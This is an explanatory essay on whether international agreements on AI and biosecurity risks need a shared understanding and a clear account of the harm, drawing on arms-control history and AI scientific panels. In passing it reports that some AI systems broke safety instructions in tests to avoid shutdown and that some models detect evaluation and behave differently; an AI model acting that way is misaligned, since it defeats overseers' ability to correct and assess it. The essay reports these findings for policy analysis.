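# Conditions for international agreement on AI and biosecurity risks

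## The claim and the agreements it concerns

In international agreements on dangerous technologies, governments accept limits on what they, and the companies and laboratories under their authority, may build, hold or use. European powers signed an early one on exploding bullets in 1868, and governments later signed others on poison gas, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. In the 2020s, researchers and officials began to propose similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and for the use of AI in biology, where it can now help design proteins and whole genomes.

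Many writers on arms control hold that an agreement of this kind depends on two conditions. The first is a shared understanding of the harm, which means that the governments believe it could happen, judge it bad for themselves, and know that the others do too. The second is a clear account of the harm, which covers how it comes about, which acts lead to it, where the line between permitted and forbidden acts lies, and how others would notice a breach. "Harm" here means the outcome the agreement exists to prevent, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, not the technology it regulates, such as equipment for making DNA. Either condition can exist without the other. Governments may fear the same outcome but be unable to describe it precisely enough to write a rule, or they may have a precise description of a danger that worries only one of them.

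### Biological risks and AI risks

Biological risks are the chances of mass illness or death from living agents such as viruses and bacteria, or from the toxins they make. These risks can be natural, as when a virus passes from animals to people and spreads, accidental, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, or deliberate, as when a state or group releases an agent to cause harm. Governments need early warning and medicines for natural outbreaks, and laboratory rules to prevent accidents. To prevent attacks, they need restraint from states that might see some use in biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, credited UN members with taking pandemics seriously, through stronger health regulations and a new Pandemic Fund, but found no matching effort on gene editing and synthetic biology. AI could add to the accidental and deliberate risks, though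 according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory proof that it works.

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, reason about science and carry out long tasks. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, sort the risks into malicious use and malfunction. Malicious use is deliberate harm done with an AI system, for instance a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The most serious malfunction is loss of control, in which a system acts outside what its operators can predict, direct or stop. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. Rivalry between states is a further danger, because a government that expects a rival's lead in AI to bring military superiority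 may cut back on safety to catch up, or threaten force to stop the rival. Malicious use may hurt only the attacker's enemies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that an uncontrolled system would endanger both its developer and the developer's rival.

### Lewis's conditions

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gives a sceptical version of the claim in his article *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, which CEPA published on August 31, 2026. Lewis led a long-running dialogue with Chinese counterparts on cybersecurity and espionage, according to ITIF's profile *James A. Lewis*.

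A study published in the journal *Science* on August 6 prompted the article. American researchers used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria rather than people. They synthesised 285 of the designs, and 16 yielded working viruses that killed *E. coli*, as Xinhua reported in *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring orders for synthetic genetic material to be screened. Others called for international agreements, and Lewis responds to these calls, listing three conditions for success.

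1. The parties must share a perception of the threat. His model is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, feared a nuclear repetition of it, and negotiated on that basis.
2. They must all agree that the risk needs addressing. Lewis keeps this apart from the perception itself, because China has voiced concern about AI as a weapon and yet seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development.
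3. The parties must be few. Every additional participant makes agreement harder, so Lewis would not start at the United Nations, and he would not seat company executives as the equals of states. He expects that Russia, Europe and perhaps India will nonetheless want to join the United States and China.

Lewis thinks an agreement could take one of two forms. Leaders could make a general political commitment not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, or negotiators could set performance limits like those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement that defines the missiles it covers by payload and range. Only the second form needs specific thresholds, so they are not a fourth condition on this list. Lewis thinks a political commitment is unlikely because the American, Russian and Chinese governments are busy with other things, and he thinks nobody yet understands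 AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. In his scheme, a clear account of the harm therefore matters a great deal for performance limits and much less for a political commitment.

Biology adds the problem of dual use: the same knowledge, equipment or software can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. Dual use complicates verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what is growing in a fermentation tank.

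Lewis concludes that calls for an international agreement on AI are "premature". He thinks governments should supplement existing arrangements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 ban on developing and stockpiling biological weapons. He suspects they may never need an agreement for AI alone.

The article is short, and the only success it offers as evidence is the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War. Some of its details are also questionable. Lewis writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japanese forces spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. He describes China as apparently unwilling to discuss AI risk seriously, but *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) notes that Washington and Beijing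 had agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI after the summit of May 2026. The three conditions could still be right, but the judgement that nobody meets them, and that talks should therefore wait, looks less secure.

### Forms of agreement and grades of feasibility

Lewis's two forms do not exhaust the possibilities. Four come up repeatedly in proposals on AI and biosecurity:

- A treaty binds its parties in international law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues.
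- A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force, such as the guiding principles for advanced AI that the G7 governments issued in 2023.
- A technical standard lays down how to build, measure or test something, and regulators may later refer to it. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have a joint subcommittee that works on standards for AI.
- An incident channel is a standing line by which one government warns another of a serious event. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for nuclear crises in 1963.

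Lamberth and Scharre (2023), who compare past cases in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that legal status has made little difference to whether agreements succeed. The Missile Technology Control Regime is not legally binding but has had some success, and during the Cold War the two superpowers held back from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement. Belligerents used poison gas in the First World War despite a legal ban. Lamberth and Scharre attribute compliance mostly to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind.

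Much disagreement in this debate comes from people using "feasible" to mean different things. In the weakest sense, an agreement is feasible if governments can sign it. The UN climate convention met this standard with deliberately loose obligations, which later protocols were meant to make precise. In a stronger sense, a feasible agreement sets duties specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a party has met them, as with the payload and range figures for missiles. In the strongest sense, it is an agreement that the parties keep, even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

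Two sides can both want a limit and know what it is, yet still fail to keep it. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, and for a time both refrained. Then, in August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. The limit was hard to keep because airmen could break it by accident.

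Keeping an agreement is also a matter of degree. Lamberth and Scharre place success on a spectrum, noting that the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators and that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked for a period before it collapsed. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* similarly describes the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as important even when states violate them. A single breach is therefore poor evidence that an agreement was never feasible.

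### Three readings of the claim

The claim that agreement "needs" a shared understanding and a clear account of the harm can mean that these two conditions are necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful. Writers shift between these meanings, and different evidence would count against each.

If the conditions are necessary, no agreement comes about without them. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, and add that it does not guarantee cooperation. Several contributors to a 2024 collection from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly describe transparency between states as necessary but not sufficient to curb biological arms racing. Examples like climate change show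 that understanding came before progress, but not that progress would have been impossible without it.

A single agreement between governments that saw the harm differently would refute the claim that agreement requires a shared understanding of the harm. Such an agreement is easy to imagine, because a government can sign to get something else. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans came to the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. A trade of advanced chips for safety promises might have produced signatures without a common view of the danger. Sheehan opposes any such trade because he thinks safety work done as a grudging concession to another country will not succeed. If he is right, governments may be able to sign an agreement without a shared understanding of the harm and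 still need that understanding to keep it.

The sufficient reading makes a stronger claim, that governments will agree once they clearly see the same harm. Whether that is plausible depends on their incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, distinguishes two main possibilities. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Two states are in this position if each gains by arming in secret whether or not the other arms. Understanding the danger better will not get them out of it unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose.

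In a coordination game, each side prefers restraint only if it expects restraint from the other. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather have company than sit alone in their favourite. Wherever one goes, the other has reason to follow, so either shop is a stable outcome. For states, the two stable outcomes are that both hold back or that both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it fits a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field) better than a prisoner's dilemma does. If so, the remaining problem is mutual confidence, and knowing that the other side fears the same outcome would directly help to build it.

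Roussel and colleagues come closest to defending sufficiency. In their model of two rival states, a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest once both believe that the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the gains from winning. Even they concede in a footnote that self-interest may not be enough, because the lack of means to verify an agreement could still block it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its result does not show whether states actually hold these beliefs.

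Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the sufficient reading. The harm of nuclear war is among the best understood and easiest to describe, yet global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while most states have given up chemical weapons, which are far less destructive. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, arguing that states give up weapons they can do without. A defender of the sufficient reading could reply that nuclear powers agree about the harm but disagree about whether disarmament would prevent it, since many of them credit the weapons with keeping the peace. That reply has some force, but it adds a condition, agreement on the remedy, which is roughly the second item on Lewis's list.

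On the helpful reading, the conditions only make agreement more likely. Lamberth and Scharre hold a view of this type. They argue that arms control is more likely to succeed when it is more desirable and more feasible, and that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Desirability is a weapon's perceived horror weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply, whether they can verify compliance, and how many states must agree. Simple, total bans have generally held up better in war than partial ones, but the United States and the Soviet Union managed very complicated missile treaties, partly because only two parties had to agree. This reading fits the historical record best, and it is also the hardest to refute because no single counterexample can disprove it.

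The implications of Lewis's verdict depend on how it is read. If a shared perception of the threat is necessary for negotiation to succeed, governments that lack one should wait. If it only helps, they can start talking without it, and the talks may help build it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, took the second approach in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue*, urging the two governments to use their talks to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Sheehan doubts that binding agreements are possible for now and expects each country to act on safety out of its own interest, but he also wants the dialogue. He argues that officials who discuss a risk in detail soon find out whether the other side has thought seriously about it.

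## What it means for governments to share an understanding of a harm

Governments may believe a harm is possible, judge that it would be bad for them, and know that other governments agree, yet still do nothing about it. A full shared understanding therefore requires a fourth step, in which each government ranks the harm high enough to commit resources to preventing it. Ministries within a government often disagree, so saying that a government "believes" something means that the officials who decide policy act on that belief.

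A hypothetical example shows how governments can complete each step but stop at the next. Two countries share a river, and the upstream country has a chemical plant on the bank. The harm is a burst tank that poisons the water.

1. *Each believes the harm possible.* Engineers in both capitals conclude that a tank could burst. But the upstream country drinks from wells, and the current would carry the poison away from it. Its government accepts that the risk is real and sees no reason to act.
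2. *Each judges it bad for itself.* Suppose the upstream country also has a city below the plant, so that both governments fear a spill. Each has kept its engineers' study secret and assumes that the other would dismiss the danger, so neither proposes talks.
3. *Each knows that the others think so.* The governments exchange their studies. Both put the chance of a spill at 1 percent a year and the damage to each country at $500 million, an expected loss of $5 million a year each. Safer tanks would cost each country $8 million a year. Both would like the danger gone, and neither will pay.
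4. *Each ranks it high enough to pay.* New studies double the estimate of the damage, so each country now expects to lose $10 million a year, and $8 million is worth paying. Neither would gain by paying the whole $16 million alone, so each needs the other's promise.

The two governments have a reason to bargain only at this point. They still have to settle which tanks the agreement covers, who inspects them and what happens if one side stops paying.

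Common knowledge, in the strict sense, requires each government to know about the harm, know that the others know, know that the others know it knows, and so on without end. Private exchanges add these layers one at a time, while a statement that all sides hear together creates them all at once. A public meeting can therefore change the situation even if nobody there learns a new fact about the danger.

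### Expert consensus, public alarm and shared words

Scientists can agree about a harm that governments disregard, or that one administration takes seriously and the next does not. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts what two American vice presidents said at international AI summits. In 2023, Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risk, including threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025, J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An agreement based on a government's understanding of a harm has to hold even when a new administration sees that harm differently.

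Public alarm can also mislead. Genetically modified crops caused intense controversy in the 1990s and 2000s, but decades of studies converged on the view that approved varieties were no riskier to health than conventional crops (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*). Alarm may push a government to act, but it doesn't show that two governments fear the same outcome.

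Using the same word is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence that governments share an understanding of a harm. Nearly every government condemns terrorism, yet UN members have been negotiating a comprehensive convention against it since 2000 without agreeing on whom the word covers. Governments that all endorse "safe AI" may be just as far from agreeing on what it means.

### How experts persuade governments

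Sometimes an event makes several governments aware of the same danger at once. Without such an event, experts have to persuade them, which is slower. But nobody would want to wait for an event if the harm might be irreversible the first time it happens.

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of the process in his 1992 article *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share the values behind their advice, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. A whole profession rarely qualifies, so in Haas's view economists do not form an epistemic community, although Keynesian economists might.

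In his account, officials turn to experts when a problem is so unfamiliar that they cannot tell which policy would serve their country. By explaining what causes what, the experts help define the country's interest. Some of them take posts in ministries and international agencies, where their view outlasts the original emergency. Because their colleagues abroad hold the same beliefs, policies in different countries converge.

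Haas had earlier studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where Algeria at first suspected that pollution controls were meant to hold back poorer countries. Its position softened after marine scientists gained influence within the government. In the same journal issue as Haas's article, Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control to a circle of American strategists whose ideas spread to Soviet scientists and officials. Both cases fit the theory, but how much of the change the experts caused remains unclear. It is hard to tell from outside whether advisers persuaded a government or were chosen because they recommended a policy it already wanted.

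AI researchers as a whole do not currently meet Haas's definition, because they lack common beliefs about causes. Bommasani notes that some experts have predicted AI would displace all human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. A smaller group, such as the specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities, might come closer.

### Scientific panels on climate and AI

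Governments also set up panels for this purpose. In 1955, the UN General Assembly created an early one, the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which assesses evidence and leaves safety standards to other bodies. Velasco and colleagues credit that separation with preserving trust in the committee's findings through periods of political tension.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, involves governments more. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who form working groups on the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways to limit it. They try to reach agreement by argument rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Representatives of 195 governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto changes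 that misstate the evidence.

The line-by-line approval is tedious, but it helps explain the panel's influence. A government that has approved a sentence in front of 194 others cannot easily claim later that it never accepted the point, and the others know this. Bommasani notes that diplomats are not supposed to reopen the approved findings in the UN climate negotiations. The procedure therefore lets each government know what the others accept, which a scientific journal cannot do. But the history of climate policy shows that governments can accept findings without being willing to pay to act on them.

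The panel's process is slow, taking five to seven years for a full cycle according to Pouget and colleagues. Critics also accuse the panel of softening its forecasts to reach political compromise. According to Bommasani, authors who need consensus concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and may play down extreme ones.

AI has two comparable efforts. The first is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. For the first full edition, in 2025, he worked with 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The second edition appeared on February 3, 2026.

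The governments' nominees could comment and dissent on the 2024 interim report, but Bengio had the final say. Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative". The report relied on published sources and could not include classified or company data. This arrangement lets scientists work quickly but commits governments to very little.

The second effort is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The members took up their posts in February 2026, first met in March, and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on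 July 1, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel warns that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of the danger. The panel does not consider state weapons programmes, because the resolution limits it to non-military matters. The only worldwide panel on AI therefore cannot study the use of AI in weapons that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits.

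At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that the panel had moved governments a long way towards a shared understanding, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (dpa-AFX, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, carried Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A commentary on a Fudan University website praised the degree of consensus among experts from different countries. These are encouraging signs but weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believe.

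No government approved the panel's text, and even the panel's members affirm only a broad consensus, without each committing to every point. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues advised against something close to this design. They wanted the UN to involve governments deeply in a slow, wide-ranging assessment, while independent scientists produced a separate annual report on the most advanced systems. They feared that a scientist-led UN process covering everything could dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' commitment. The panel's seven domains range from agriculture to child safety, which gives some support to the worry about dilution. Whether the worry about commitment is borne out will depend on what governments do with the findings. According to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will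 inform a second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Whether the evidence on AI can settle

Many people doubt that any panel could do for AI what the IPCC did for climate. Their first reason is that AI advances so quickly that an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems several generations old. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months.

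The second reason is disagreement among researchers. At a February 2026 session recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI researchers, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or how to read the existing evidence. Policymakers then face what the United Nations panel calls an evidence dilemma. They may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but proof may come too late to help if they wait for it.

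Bommasani responds to the point about disagreement by noting that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. Bommasani adds that people who disagree about the main question can still agree on narrower ones, such as how to measure what AI systems can do, and on how to reduce their uncertainty. For instance, experts who dispute the danger of openly released models largely accept that the right test is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

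Velasco and colleagues call for faster reporting cycles and for panels that draw on industry and social science as well as academic research. The UN panel wrote its first assessment in about three months and plans short briefs on urgent topics between annual reports. This suggests that a panel can keep up better than the comparison with the IPCC implies, provided it doesn't need governments to approve every line.

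Bengio argues that policymakers do not need certainty. He compares catastrophic AI risk to climate tipping points, where past evidence is too thin to prove that a particular one will occur, but the damage would be so great that governments should pay attention anyway. This is reasonable advice, and it makes the first of the four steps easier, since that step requires only a belief that the harm is possible. It helps less with the last step, because a government deciding how much to spend has to roughly estimate the probability, and experts differ most on that estimate. Bommasani observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which a search for consensus tends to sideline.

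Lack of access to evidence may be harder to overcome than slowness or disagreement, because a panel that works quickly and argues fairly can still lack the data to settle a question. Climate researchers in any country can study the same atmosphere, but the developers of the most advanced AI systems know far more about them than outsiders do, and government experts mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

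### The Cuban crisis and the test ban

The Cuban Missile Crisis, Lewis's model case, began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. Both governments already knew that nuclear war was possible and would be ruinous. During the thirteen-day crisis, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev also told each other so, in letters that could take many hours to transmit and translate.

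Two agreements followed in 1963. The first, in June, set up the hotline, a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On August 5, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow fits the claim that agreement needs a shared understanding. Both governments had just learned that slow communication could make a crisis worse, each had seen the other learn it, and the hotline cost little.

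The test ban is harder to interpret. Its most direct benefit was to reduce radioactive fallout, which the UN's radiation committee had documented in reports in 1958 and 1962. The three governments had been negotiating a ban since 1958, so they understood the harm for years without agreeing to stop it. The crisis probably raised the priority they gave to an agreement. The governments also made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, which ended a dispute over how many inspections Moscow would allow on its soil. They had other reasons to agree too. Both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and Kennedy hoped to slow China's progress towards a bomb.

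China and France refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Their scientists understood fallout as well as anyone's, and both governments believed it was harmful, but they put building an independent nuclear force ahead of preventing that harm. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

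The test ban is consistent with the idea that agreement requires a shared understanding of the harm, since the governments that ranked the harm low stayed out. But this is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if states gave up atmospheric tests only because they no longer needed them.

Nuclear diplomacy suggests that a government's understanding of a harm depends on its position as well as its information. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, and a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The study also concludes that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could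 destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. It finds a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers develop a shared understanding of "AI stability". If the study is right, experts will struggle to convince a government that it is in danger while it thinks it is winning.

### Chernobyl and early notification

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of April 28, after the fallout had crossed several borders and workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected it.

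Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna in less than four weeks that summer. States adopted it on September 26, and it entered into force on October 27, six months after the explosion. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and report what happened, when and where. It must then give them the information they need to protect themselves, including the likely cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and the protective measures it has taken or planned. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary.

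Of the three cases, Chernobyl is the best evidence that a shared understanding can bring about an agreement. Experts had worried about accidents at least since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in January 1985. Governments therefore had a description of the harm and much of a draft before Chernobyl, but they lacked a sense of urgency and the assurance that others shared it. The accident gave them both within days, and the Soviet Union signed the agreement along with its Cold War opponents.

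However, governments shared a fairly limited understanding of the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the reactor's operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers did not shift the emphasis to design faults until 1992. Governments could agree that neighbours should be told about the next accident without agreeing on why the reactor exploded. The duty to warn also demanded little of them, because a state could meet it without giving up a reactor or admitting inspectors. They adopted a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves only in 1994. An AI incident channel would work in much the same way, which suggests that governments may need to share very little beyond the wish for a warning.

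### The ozone treaties

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine there and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Their theory was plausible, but estimates of the eventual damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the long-run loss of ozone at about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982, and 2 to 4 percent in 1984, so to a sceptic the problem seemed to be shrinking.

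Governments nevertheless signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on March 22, 1985. They disagreed about the danger. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted controls on CFCs, while the European Community, home to large producers, resisted a phase-out. The convention therefore committed its parties to research, information exchange and "appropriate measures" that it left undefined.

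Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply each spring. No model had predicted this hole in the ozone layer, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle had caused it. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the hole. Two weeks later, the mission's scientists announced their first findings, which pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs. Another assessment in March 1988 found ozone losses over the populated northern latitudes.

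The protocol nonetheless set specific limits, requiring industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately kept the unexplained hole out of the talks and worked from the general theory. Haas credited the agreement to a transatlantic community of atmospheric scientists and officials. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that this overstates the role of agreed knowledge. In her account, the hole made precaution persuasive before anyone could explain it, and advocates in government agencies chose how to present the uncertain science.

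Governments signed the Vienna Convention while still divided over how serious the danger was, which suggests that they can sign a treaty without first sharing an understanding of the harm. The Montreal Protocol suggests that specific duties do require more common ground, but what the parties shared was a judgement that the risk was worth insuring against, while the main causal question was still open. As the evidence grew stronger, they tightened the rules. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

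## What makes an account of a harm clear enough to write into an agreement

The delegates at Montreal could not explain the hole over Antarctica, but they could name five gases, a base year and a percentage, and they wrote a treaty around those. An account of a harm can therefore have large gaps and still be usable, provided it answers five questions that any drafter has to face. The 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking answers all of them:

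- *How does the harm come about?* Someone takes over an aircraft by force or threats, which endangers everyone on board.
- *Which act or object does the agreement cover?* It covers seizing or controlling an aircraft, attempting to, and helping someone who does.
- *Where does the line lie?* The aircraft must be "in flight", a period that starts when the crew have closed all the outside doors after boarding and ends when someone opens one to let people off.
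- *What would an observer see?* The plane leaves its route, the crew call for help, and the passengers can testify afterwards.
- *Who is responsible?* The hijacker is. The state where the hijacker turns up must also either extradite the person or pass the case to its own prosecutors.

A treaty can survive a weak answer to one of these questions, but each weak answer creates a problem. If nobody knows what a breach would look like, the parties have to trust each other's claims that they are complying. If nobody has settled who is responsible, a government can blame a breach on a company or a rogue officer.

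An account of a harm can be clear whether or not the harm is frightening. "Killer robots" are easy to picture, but *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that people picture a robot soldier, while these weapons are defined by how they work rather than how they look. Few people worry about armies that steer storms, yet the negotiators of the 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification recorded that a "widespread" effect covers several hundred square kilometres and a "long-lasting" one persists for months, or about a season. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, are a newer example of a harm that scientists have described in detail but most people have never heard of.

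### Three ways to draw a line

The Biological Weapons Convention bans materials according to their purpose. Article I covers biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventive). An anthrax culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory would therefore be unlawful in a weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly covers toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", which include farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

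A ban defined by purpose covers substances that nobody has invented yet. But it is much harder to verify, because inspectors have to infer purpose from quantities, equipment and secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this easier by adding lists of chemicals and limits on quantities. For instance, no party may hold more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the most restrictive list.

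A measurable limit replaces an inference about purpose with a figure. The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest export rules to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The seven governments that founded the regime in 1987 took 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the shortest range that would matter strategically in a small region. Engineers can check both figures, but the rules have to account for missiles flying further with lighter loads. Chemical and biological warheads can also weigh much less than nuclear ones. By 1993 the members had added missiles that a buyer intended for such warheads, whatever the payload, which again required them to infer the buyer's purpose.

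The choice of number also determines which countries have to give something up. Lewis, in his CEPA article, recalls that in talks on conventional weapons China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A government may object to a clear figure because it can see which countries the figure would bind.

Drafters can also name an act. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally "delivers, places, discharges or detonates" a lethal device in a public place, intending to kill, seriously injure or cause extensive destruction. Prosecutors still have to prove intent, but a bomb in a railway station leaves little doubt about what sort of act took place. But a list of acts covers only those its drafters thought of. The attackers of September 11, 2001 were hijackers under the 1970 convention, but no aviation treaty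 made using an airliner as a weapon a separate offence until governments negotiated one in Beijing in 2010.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare laser attacks on people illegal. Most governments knew nothing about such weapons and took them for science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes four expert meetings that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, held between 1989 and 1991 to document the injury. The experts first asked whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons on any scale and whether the weapons would blind people. They then studied the physics and the medicine. At the third meeting they compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The last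 meeting dealt with the law, and most participants recommended adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons.

The medical account of blinding lasers was specific. According to the ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a question-and-answer document from before the ban, the eye magnifies light at least 100,000 times when focusing it on the retina, so a beam too weak to harm other tissue can destroy the central retina. No treatment restores the sight of soldiers blinded this way, whereas about 60 percent of war casualties survive and recover fully. Goggles block only known wavelengths, and even a portable laser can switch between several within a second.

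The evidence that armies would use laser weapons was weaker. The ICRC relied on trade journals, one of which reported in 1993 that 1,100 anti-personnel lasers had gone into field tests. Inter Press Service mentioned reports of laser attacks in the Iran-Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia, but called them unsubstantiated. The injury was thus well understood, but there were no confirmed victims, and most governments remained indifferent for several years.

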